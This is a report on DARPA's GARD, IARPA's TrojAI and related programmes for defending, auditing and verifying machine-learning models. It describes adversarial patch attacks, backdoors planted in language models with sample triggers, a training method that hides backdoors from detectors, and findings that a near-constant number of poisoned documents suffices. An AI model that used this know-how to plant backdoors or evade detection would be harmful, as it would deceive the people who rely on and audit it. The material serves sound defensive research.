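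APRICOT, short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, is a set of images for testing object detectors against physical patches. Researchers who print their own patches and photograph them in different places have trouble comparing results, because the light, the camera and the printer all affect them. A shared set of images removes most of that variation. The research organisation MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios for Armory.

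Google Research contributed teaching material, including "test dummies", which are defences based on common ideas that Google's researchers already know to be broken. A student tries to find out why one fails and learns to recognise the same mistake elsewhere. This material was worth funding because better software alone would not stop designers from testing their defences badly.

The theory made slower progress. In 2023, a year before the programme ended, its manager, Draper, said that "the practice is ahead of the theory" and that there was "still a long way to go". Draper again compared the field with encryption, where engineers can state how much harder a longer key makes an attacker's job. Nobody could state how much work it would take to fool a given image model, although GARD had funded researchers to make that possible.

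Outsiders also noticed the tools more than the defences. The policy report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) lists a testbed, a toolbox and a dataset as GARD's results.

### Test scores for the baselines

Armory's public documentation includes scores for a number of attacks, and some of them look very poor. They are easy to misread, because the defences tested are baselines supplied with Armory for the GARD teams to beat.

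Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports on patches designed to make a detector report an object the attacker has chosen. One attack uses the small-step search from adversarial training, but changes only the pixels inside the patch. It succeeded in 99% of 100 tests against the undefended detector, and in 99% against the detector with the baseline defence. Patch size made little difference, with small patches succeeding 97% of the time and medium and large ones every time.

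A different attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded 56% of the time without the defence and 61% of the time with it. The defence gave little protection against this attack, but a five-point difference in 100 tests could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that the defence made the attack more effective.

Other tests used street scenes and overhead views from CARLA, a driving simulator. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives scores in mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds objects, draws boxes in the right places and labels them correctly. In one overhead test with an ordinary colour camera, a patch reduced an undefended detector's score from 0.65 to 0.05. The detector missed 80% of the objects, up from 29% before the attack, and reported an average of 56 objects per image that were not there, up from three.

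These scores make it possible to try out DARPA's formulas on real measurements, with mAP in place of accuracy. The results are an illustration rather than official GARD scores. The last column is the DIBD of a perfect defence, one that brings the score under attack back to *N*:

| Simulated scene and attack | *N* | *P* | *B* | Share of loss the baseline recovers | Highest possible DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
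| Street, colour camera, Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | Below zero | Not meaningful |
| Street, colour and depth, Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 89% | 1.1 |
| Street, colour and depth, Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 18% | 5.7 |
| Overhead, colour and depth, Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 4% | 26 |

In the first row, the baseline made things worse, so *B* − *P* is negative and any new defence that helped would get a negative DIBD. In the second row, the baseline repaired nearly all the damage, so a perfect defence would miss even the Phase 1 goal of 1.3. Only the last two rows leave enough room to reach the final goal of 3 for images. Each row comes from just 20 test images, so a difference of a few hundredths means little, but DIBD depends on differences that small. Moving *B* in the last row from 0.16 to 0.17 would cut the highest possible score from 26 to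 about 17.

Armory's testers left some results blank because their version of the baseline defence for colour-camera images blocked a calculation that one of the attacks relies on. The defence was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and may destroy a delicate perturbation. To their credit, the testers did not run a weaker attack instead and publish a flattering score.

### Did any defence meet the final goals?

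The main public records do not contain scores for the teams' own defences, which are needed to judge whether those defences met DARPA's goals. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech have released the code for their submissions and the trained parameters of their models, but their release page gives no scores. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's official page, describes the aims and lists the public tools but does not report a DFOM or DIBD for any team. The theory and defence teams also had to publish papers, which may contain results for particular defences. However, a high score against one attack would not be enough, because DARPA set its goals for a range of scenarios and three types of data.

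Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024, event transcript). This may well be true, but a defence can be the best available and still recover much less than 95% of the lost accuracy, so the remark is not evidence that a team met the final goals. Intel and Georgia Tech published their models, so an outside researcher could in principle test them with Armory.

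DARPA's ambitions became more modest over the four years. In 2019 Siegelmann said machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". By 2023 Draper did not expect any one defence to be perfect forever, and pointed out that nobody had found such a "silver bullet" in cybersecurity either. Draper hoped all developers would use ART, so that when someone discovered a new attack, researchers could write a defence and everyone could install it quickly.

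Updating defences as new attacks appear, as antivirus software does, is probably more realistic than building general ones, but it retreats from GARD's original aim of no longer answering attacks one at a time. Updates help only after someone has noticed the attack, and Draper had told Federal News Network that when attackers do well, "you don't know you're being attacked". A company can send a correction to a million cars overnight after the first few misread a sign, whereas an army may first encounter a new adversarial patch during a critical operation.

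### The budget and the handover

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Intel called its share a "multimillion-dollar" effort over four years. Neither figure gives the cost of the whole programme, and DARPA had not fixed the size of the contracts when it invited bids. For comparison, DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in AI Next, its campaign to advance AI for national security. Draper believed GARD was the largest project of its kind.

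In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), a handover that DARPA counts as a successful transition. The Pentagon had created the office in 2022 to speed up its use of AI, and Turek called it a natural partner because it can pass tools on to the whole department.

It is less clear what the military did with the tools. Turek said that CDAO could adapt them to military needs, but did not name a weapon, a sensor or an office that was using them. Adapting them would take substantial work, because GARD's researchers had not used military systems or data. A defence that works on photographs of street signs needs new tests, and may need new training, before anyone uses it on radar images of ships.

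*GARD* (2022), from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes the programme's tools and where to get them. The programme left attacking military AI in the field to later work, mainly DARPA's SABER programme.

### Who maintains the tools now?

Draper wanted a community of users to keep the tools going after 2024, with IBM maintaining ART and Two Six maintaining Armory, but the two tools have fared differently.

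ART is still being updated. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that this version added support for recent models in the YOLO family, a popular line of fast object detectors, and removed support for some older software. A small update, 1.20.1, followed. *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page on the open-source project index Good First Issue, shows a change to the code in December 2025, well after DARPA's funding ended.

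ART has also had a security flaw. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-31229*, an entry in a Croatian database of software flaws, reports that one component in versions up to 1.20.1 can run hidden code when it loads a model file. An attacker who gets a doctored file into the testing system could take control of the computer running the tests. The flaw affects only a component for one computing platform, but GARD set out to help people who test other organisations' models, and they have to open those organisations' files.

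Armory is in worse shape. Two Six Labs reserved the original version for GARD's own researchers and directed everyone else to a rewritten one, armory-library, which is easier to build into other software. The original code last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. Two Six Labs describes the replacement as under active development, but as of October 2025 its latest release was from June 2024, according to piwheels' *armory-library*. Unreleased work may be continuing. Although software can remain useful for years without a new release, a testbed becomes outdated faster than most programs because its value depends on including current attacks.

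### Object detectors in 2026

Object detection, part of the field that GARD wanted to organise, still lacks a shared way of testing defences. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) report that defences for object detectors lag behind those for image classifiers and are nearly impossible to compare properly, because researchers use different datasets, measures of success and limits on how much an attacker may change an image.

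Object detectors are harder to defend than classifiers, partly because they can fail in more ways. A classifier gives one label, which is right or wrong. A detector can miss a lorry, label it as a bus, put the box in the wrong place or report ten lorries on an empty road. A defence may prevent one of these failures but not the others, and a single score such as mAP does not show which. Winter and colleagues therefore measure labelling and position errors separately. They also compare attacks by how visible the changes are, because an attack that badly degrades the image would be expected to succeed.

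Their results give some support to the idea behind GARD. Detectors trained on a mixture of strong attacks, some moving the boxes and some changing the labels, were more robust than detectors trained on any one attack, so variety in training does help a defence to generalise. But the researchers already knew about every attack in the mixture, and robustness to more known attacks is still some way from the protection against unknown ones that DARPA hoped for.

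They also found that modern attacks computed on one detector often fail on detectors that use transformers, a newer design that relates every part of an image to every other part. This is useful protection against an opponent who has to guess which model the defender is using. The finding is much weaker evidence of protection against an opponent who has stolen a copy of the detector, or downloaded the same public model, and can compute an attack on it directly.

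The benchmark offers a better way to compare defences, but only against digital changes to the image. It leaves out patches, so it doesn't test defences against an attack that might worry an army, such as a printed sheet on the roof of a lorry.

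## IARPA's TrojAI programme: finding models that have been tampered with

In February 2019, the month in which DARPA announced GARD, the intelligence agencies' research body IARPA announced TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) to find models containing backdoors before anyone uses them. Unlike a printed sheet on a lorry, which fools a detector built in good faith, a backdoor is a fault already inside the model when the buyer receives it. Detection programs had to estimate the probability that a finished model contained a backdoor, without seeing its training data.

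IARPA set the problem this way because many organisations buy or download models and cannot check how they were trained. IARPA (2024) gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary who planted a backdoor in it could choose a trigger that exists naturally in the world, and display the trigger only when it was useful.

Research began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. Most public information about the results comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme's own manager, testers and contractors wrote it, but they are frank about what failed.

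A backdoored model can look like one that simply performs badly. If a model keeps labelling stop signs as speed limit signs, the cause may be a trigger or poor training. Clean models also have adversarial examples, so a search for a patch that changes the label may find one in a model nobody has tampered with. The testers tried to make their models accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms persisted. Some came from "natural trojans", shortcuts that a clean model learns without tampering, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these too, so a false alarm may still point to a real weakness.

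### How NIST tested the detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme's rounds, about half of them with backdoors. For the June 2020 round, they published 1,000 labelled image classifiers for the teams to study and withheld 200 more, 100 as the test set and 100 as a reserve.

The testers typically planted backdoors as in the BadNets experiment, by adding a trigger to some training pictures and changing their labels. Here the trigger was a coloured polygon on one type of traffic sign. They often put the polygon on other types of sign without changing the labels, so that the model would react to it only on the chosen type. Later triggers worked only in one position or colour, or tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. One object detector failed to detect a zebra with a patch on it but still detected the rest of the herd.

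Each team built a detector, packaged it in a container and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on the hidden models with no internet connection, so nobody could inspect those models by hand or adjust the detector during the run. The detector estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours, they might have improved their scores by trial and error on the same hidden models. NIST could check for this with the reserve set.

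Later rounds included fewer labelled models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored. This was closer to the situation of a real buyer, who is unlikely to have a thousand labelled models.

### The two scores

Cross-entropy penalises a detector for giving a low probability to the right answer:

$$\text{CE}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Here *n* is the number of models, *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model has a backdoor, and *y* is 1 if the model has one and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. The programme's target was 0.345, which a detector would reach if it always gave the right answer a probability of 71%.

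The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures only how well the detector ranks the models. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

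Suppose a detector examines four models:

| Model | Probability of a backdoor | Cross-entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored A | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Backdoored B | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Clean C | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| Clean D | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The average penalty of 0.51 misses the target, mostly because of the detector's confident mistake on C. The detector correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model (all but the pair B and C), so its AUC is 0.75.

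Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid heavy penalties, and the programme eventually made AUC its main score. AUC is more lenient because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models. A detector that gave 0.52 to every backdoored model and 0.48 to every clean one would have a perfect AUC but a cross-entropy of 0.65, barely better than guessing. A buyer with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against, and needs to know what probability should cause alarm.

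### Reconstructing the trigger or analysing the weights

Trigger inversion tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the method takes clean pictures of one class and searches for a single small patch that makes the model give all of them another label. It adjusts the patch in small steps, much as the attack in adversarial training does, and repeats the search for other classes. If one patch is unusually small and reliable, the model probably has a backdoor.

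The search is slow. On object detectors, existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, but the rules of one round allowed only ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and regions of the image. Text raised a different problem, because a program cannot change a word by a small amount. The same team's PICCOLO method replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which the program can adjust gradually. The method then checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to the most likely words.

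Weight analysis looks for traces of tampering in a model's parameters, often without running the model. The program computes summary figures for each layer, such as the average and largest values, and a separate classifier learns from labelled models which patterns are associated with backdoors. A team at the University of California, San Diego used a simpler method based on the sum of each class's weights in the last layer. If a trigger works on any image, the model must assign a much wider range of inputs to the trigger's target class than to other classes, so the target class's weights tend to have an unusually large sum.

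Weight analysis is usually quick, but it needs labelled models similar to the suspect one, and it produces only a probability. It also works less well on large models, where a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes. Trigger inversion can produce a trigger that a sceptical buyer can test. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

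### Results by round

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds, followed by that detector's cross-entropy. A dash means their summaries, which the teams wrote themselves, list no result. The trigger column includes some related methods for studying a model's responses without reconstructing a trigger.

| Round | Models | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
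|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91, 0.30 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93, 0.34 | – |
| March 2021 | Text sentiment | 0.95, 0.31 | – |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92, 0.31 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96, 0.17 | 0.96, 0.26 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86, 0.48 | 0.99, 0.10 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware detectors | – | 0.99, 0.15 |
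| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93, 0.28 | 0.75, 0.64 |
| July 2023 | Agents in a simple game | 1.00, 0.11 | 1.00, 0.05 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.72, 0.97 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00, 0.28 | – |

Most of these detectors met the target, but results did not steadily improve or worsen. Detection was often easy in small models with a narrow task, though both approaches failed on the network traffic classifiers.

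The perfect score on language models in April 2024 is the least informative in the table. The test used only 12 hidden models, which the testers had trained to link fixed phrases. Given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a backdoored model would supply the other two. Purdue's BAIT method exploited a similar weakness. It tried each word in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden response and checked whether the model continued with abnormal certainty.

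The testers then made the triggered behaviour more varied. In one example, the trigger caused the model to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product, worded differently each time, so there was no longer a fixed sentence to find. In the October 2024 round, with 136 hidden language models, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0. Answering 0.5 every time would have given a better cross-entropy. The detectors failed even though the language models were fairly small, with the largest in the programme having 9 billion parameters.

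### Signs of backdoors, or habits of the testers?

The same testers made the hidden and published models in each round, usually by the same method. A detector could therefore score well by recognising patterns in how the testers built their models, but fail on a backdoor that someone else had made. NIST warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate "general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

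The testers checked this by running the detectors from each of three image rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's detector did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the rounds before and after. None of the detectors from the middle round worked well on the next one. The Purdue team's later detectors did better on earlier rounds, which Reese and colleagues count as a success. But the team had been able to study the earlier models by then, so this is weaker evidence that the detectors would work on backdoors their designers have not seen, which is what a buyer needs.

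The two rounds on object detectors show the same pattern. In August 2022 the testers used two model designs and one dataset, and both trigger inversion and weight analysis reached an AUC of 0.96. In February 2023 they used a wider variety of designs and data. Trigger inversion fell only to 0.93, but weight analysis fell to 0.75, so weight analysis seems to have depended much more on the models being alike.

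Detectors did not score much worse on the reserve models than on the test models, so teams had apparently not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions. The objection still stands, because the reserve models were built by the same process as the test models.

Detectors had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times. The testers had originally excluded models with such backdoors for not meeting their standards. On question-answering models, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker, which suggests it was responding to something fairly general. Four detectors with perfect scores on language models were then tested on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did roughly no better than guessing.

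No round fully tested detectors against an opponent who had studied them. Researchers at Indiana University, who were part of the programme, designed a training method called GRASP that makes a trigger harder to find by searching in small steps. It got backdoors past detectors that rely on such a search. On balance, the objection holds for weight analysis and for the perfect language-model scores. It is less damaging to trigger inversion on image models, as that method coped with more variety but remained open to adaptive attacks.

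Outside researchers can continue the testing because NIST has published the programme's official and leftover models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns that some may be poorly trained.

### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a suspect model is safe but may waste a lot of money, so in its last year TrojAI also scored attempts to repair models. Some methods reject or clean suspicious inputs while the model is running, and others change the model. For example, Selective Amnesia retrains a model on randomly labelled pictures until it no longer performs its task or responds to the backdoor trigger, then trains it on the task again with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

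The programme scores a repair by its fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that it preserves. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

The best method for image classifiers that Reese and colleagues describe scored 0.94 according to one part of their report and 0.97 according to another. It corrects the model's internal signals as the model runs, using 300 reference pictures for comparison, and leaves the parameters unchanged. Its designers at the research institute SRI had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, a collection that few buyers could assemble.

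For language models the best score was 0.52, which overstates the repair's success because the scoring counts a clean model as a fully removed backdoor. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best repair, triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Another team reduced this to about 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a general knowledge exam with four choices per question, no better than guessing.

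Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that after a repair "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". They advise organisations to check where models and data come from, filter inputs and monitor how models behave in use, rather than rely on one safeguard.

### Poisoning large language models

Planting a backdoor in a language model may take less effort than researchers once thought. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would be harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text).

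The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so an attacker had to control a roughly 43 times smaller share of it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. Their largest model is small by commercial standards, and the pattern may not hold for larger ones. But developers have no reason to think that a large volume of data will protect them, and a larger volume makes the bad documents harder to find. DARPA's AI Forge programme has since made compromised training data one of its research challenges.

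Work on detecting such backdoors has continued since TrojAI ended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) adapts trigger inversion by searching for the words that, placed before a prompt, make the model's output most malicious. This requires a way to measure malice, so the method suits backdoors that produce dangerous instructions but would probably miss ones that insert advertisements.

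Other researchers have examined the inner workings of models with a harmless backdoor, a trigger that makes the model switch from one language to another. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 24 billion parameters. They identified the ten attention heads (components that relate words to one another) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. The backdoor largely relied on components that the model needs for ordinary work, which may help to explain why crude repairs do so much damage.

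A backdoor's signal can also be hard to recognise inside the model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state still identified the text as English through most of the later layers, although the trigger had already started the switch to another language. A defence that checked those layers for signs of another language would have missed the backdoor.

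*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and removal in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features responded reliably enough to the trigger to make good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off some other features, in the main stream of information passed between layers, could suppress it. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, which a buyer inspecting an unfamiliar model would not.

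## DARPA programmes that seek guarantees: Assured Autonomy, ANSR, AIQ and CLARA

GARD and TrojAI relied on tests, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs no tester thought of. DARPA has funded work on such guarantees through four programmes. Assured Autonomy (from 2017) worked on vehicles, ANSR (2022) and CLARA (2026) combine machine learning with logical rules, and AIQ (2024) looks for a mathematical way to predict what a model can do.

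### A proof about a very small network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a stated set. Suppose a toy network steers an aircraft by the brightness of two patches in a camera image, *x*₁ on the left and *x*₂ on the right, each between 0 and 1. It calculates:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-0.8)\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

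The result *y* is how many degrees to steer right. The max(0, …) step replaces negative numbers with zero, and real networks repeat this or a similar step thousands or millions of times.

In one picture *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0.3, so the network steers 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 degrees to the right. Engineers want to show that it will still steer at least 0.4 degrees to the right if the light changes either brightness by up to 0.1. Testing cannot settle this, because there are endless combinations to try. Instead they can carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

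- *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *x*₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
- *h*₁ lies between 2(0.5) − 0.4 = 0.6 and 2(0.7) − 0.2 = 1.2.
- *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.8 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
- *y* therefore lies between 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

This proves that the aircraft will steer right, but not that it will steer right by 0.4 degrees. The lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of *h*₁, which occurs only when *x*₁ is 0.5, with the highest value of *h*₂, which occurs only when *x*₁ is 0.7, and *x*₁ cannot have both values in the same picture.

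A more exact method splits the problem into two cases. Where *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 0.8, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is at least 0.6. Everywhere else, *y* equals *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.8, which is at least 0.5. The requirement therefore holds for every picture in the box.

The extra precision requires more computation, because every max step that could have either outcome may double the number of cases. Fifty such steps give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion. Practical tools rule out many of them early, but large networks still leave too many to check. The proof also covers only inputs inside the box, so it doesn't apply to a picture in which *x*₁ is 0.75. Nor does it show whether the aircraft ought to be steering right.

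### Assured Autonomy and the taxiing aircraft

Assured Autonomy dealt with vehicles that use machine learning to perceive or steer. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the aim as continual assurance, which means gathering evidence of safety both before a vehicle enters use and while it runs. At design time, engineers look for failures and prove what they can. At run time, monitors check the vehicle and can override its learned parts. Both kinds of evidence go into an assurance case, an argument that breaks a claim such as "the aircraft will stay on the taxiway" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

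The best-documented demonstration uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft on the ground. A neural network uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. An ordinary handwritten program turns the two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

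Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for conditions that would make it stray further. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. Some runs began up to 8 metres off the line, so the aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. It did so in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

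Boeing had not told the researchers which pictures it used for training, so they had to infer the gaps in the training data from TaxiNet's failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and at a point about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared. When they gave the steering program the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, the failed runs passed, so the network was at fault.

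They then retrained the network on new pictures from the simulator:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures of difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway, and still tended to stray several metres at the crossing. In a separate attempt, the researchers further trained the version that had passed 82% of runs, using added pictures of the crossing, and it then passed only 73%. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy. Their analysis is "formal" in that they wrote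 the requirement and the range of conditions in precise mathematical languages, but it doesn't prove that no failures remain.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, came closer to a guarantee by calculating a probability of failure. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures and counted each kind of mistake. The network was right 96% of the time when the aircraft pointed left but only 52% when it pointed right, perhaps because of the camera's position. The researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of these rates and combined it with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A program called a model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

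They also added a guard, which checks the network's internal signals and rejects pictures that the network is likely to misjudge. About 82% of pictures passed. The network judged the heading correctly in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all pictures, and the calculated chance of an accident fell. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another picture, and it stops the aircraft after a set number of failures in a row.

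The calculation treats each picture's result as independent of the others. If 17.9% of pictures fail the check, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But mud on the lens would spoil all three pictures, and the shadow that caused TaxiNet's errors stayed in view for much of the afternoon. Consecutive errors give the aircraft less chance to recover than scattered ones, so the true risk could well be higher than calculated.

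### Monitors around an unverified network

Aviation standards require evidence that software does what its designers intended and nothing else. Engineers can trace each part of an ordinary program to a requirement, but a network's parameters do not correspond to requirements in this way. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how the company Collins Aerospace left TaxiNet's network unverified and surrounded it with monitors:

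- The GPS monitor estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from satellite signals.
- The vision monitor finds the line with conventional edge detection, and takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration when the GPS and vision monitors are both unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the current picture resembles the training data.

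A control program picks the best estimate available and orders the aircraft to carry on, slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on the runway. The Collins team used a formal specification to generate the parts that choose the monitor and the response, with a proof that these parts follow the specification. To test the system, they deliberately trained networks badly, for example on morning pictures only, and ran them in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

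Cofer raises the possible problem that the monitors and the backup have to be easier to verify than the network. A buyer might also wonder why the aircraft needs a network if an ordinary program can find the line well enough to supervise it. Collins answers that the network gives better accuracy and efficiency, while the monitors provide safety. This approach works for painted lines but is harder to apply to a task such as telling soldiers from civilians, for which no simple conventional program exists.

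DARPA reports that in a live test with a small aircraft, the assurance tools detected and steered round an obstacle, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. The 18-month first phase also included a military buggy and an underwater vehicle. HRL Laboratories built the buggy's tools, which included computer-checked proofs and a monitor that measures how far the vehicle's behaviour departs from the mathematical model behind the proofs. The underwater vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map, using much less time and energy than before. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said the technologies still needed important work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changing surroundings.

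### ANSR: rules for learned perception

In 2022 DARPA began ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules. A network might turn a drone's video into facts such as "crowd in the square", and a reasoning program could then plan a route under the rule that the drone must not fly over crowds. Engineers can prove that the plan obeys the rule, provided the network has spotted the crowd. This is much harder to prove when a single network goes straight from video to flight path.

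DARPA chose city surveillance as a test. A fully autonomous system would build a picture of a crowded, changing district, work out who was friendly, hostile or neutral, and find safe routes. The task suits a combined system because it needs both perception and planning. But guarantees are difficult to obtain in this setting, because the rules can use only facts that someone has defined, and a real street contains many things that fit no category.

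### AIQ: predicting what a model can do

AIQ is about generative models, which produce text or images. In the programme's broad agency announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA hypothesises that mathematical methods, with better measurement and modelling, "will allow guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities".

DARPA considers existing evaluation methods ad hoc, and gives the example of abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew. Later research traced the apparent jumps to poor scoring, which made gradual improvement look sudden. For example, if a model gets a mark only when all five digits of its answer are right, a steady rise in its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% raises its score from about 3% (0.5⁵) to 59% (0.9⁵).

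The programme has three levels, each with its own test:

- For specific problems, researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others. Predictions should be within 5% of the true value.
- For classes of problems, they predict how well it will answer a whole kind of question, including kinds that combine several skills.
- For "natural classes", they work out which designs suit a given class of problems. A test might be to say whether Llama or Phi-2, two open models, would do better at logical reasoning.

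Some teams develop the mathematics and others test it at scale, and, as in GARD, no organisation could do both. DARPA planned two phases of 18 months and told bidders to budget from January 2025, so the first phase would end in mid-2026 and the programme in early 2028. Phi-2 dates from 2023, so a method that works on it would need to be tested again on current models.

One tool DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. In the toy network above, the output never changes by more than three times the largest change in either brightness. The output for the original picture was 0.8, so if neither brightness changes by more than 0.1, the output stays between 0.5 and 1.1. This holds for every picture in the box. For a large model, it is hard to find a multiplier small enough to be useful.

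The 5% target is a much weaker kind of guarantee. If a method predicts that a model will succeed 98% of the time and the model succeeds 94% of the time, the prediction meets the target, even though the model fails three times as often as predicted. This would matter little for a program that summarises reports but a great deal for one that helps to fly an aircraft.

### CLARA: logic inside the learning

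According to DARPA's *CLARA*, industry usually attaches a reasoning tool to a language model or similar system, an approach that gives only weak assurance. CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is meant to build reasoning into the way a model learns and answers.

In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Grosof (2026) defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. The system should prove each answer automatically and show the proof in steps that a subject expert can follow without knowing any logic.

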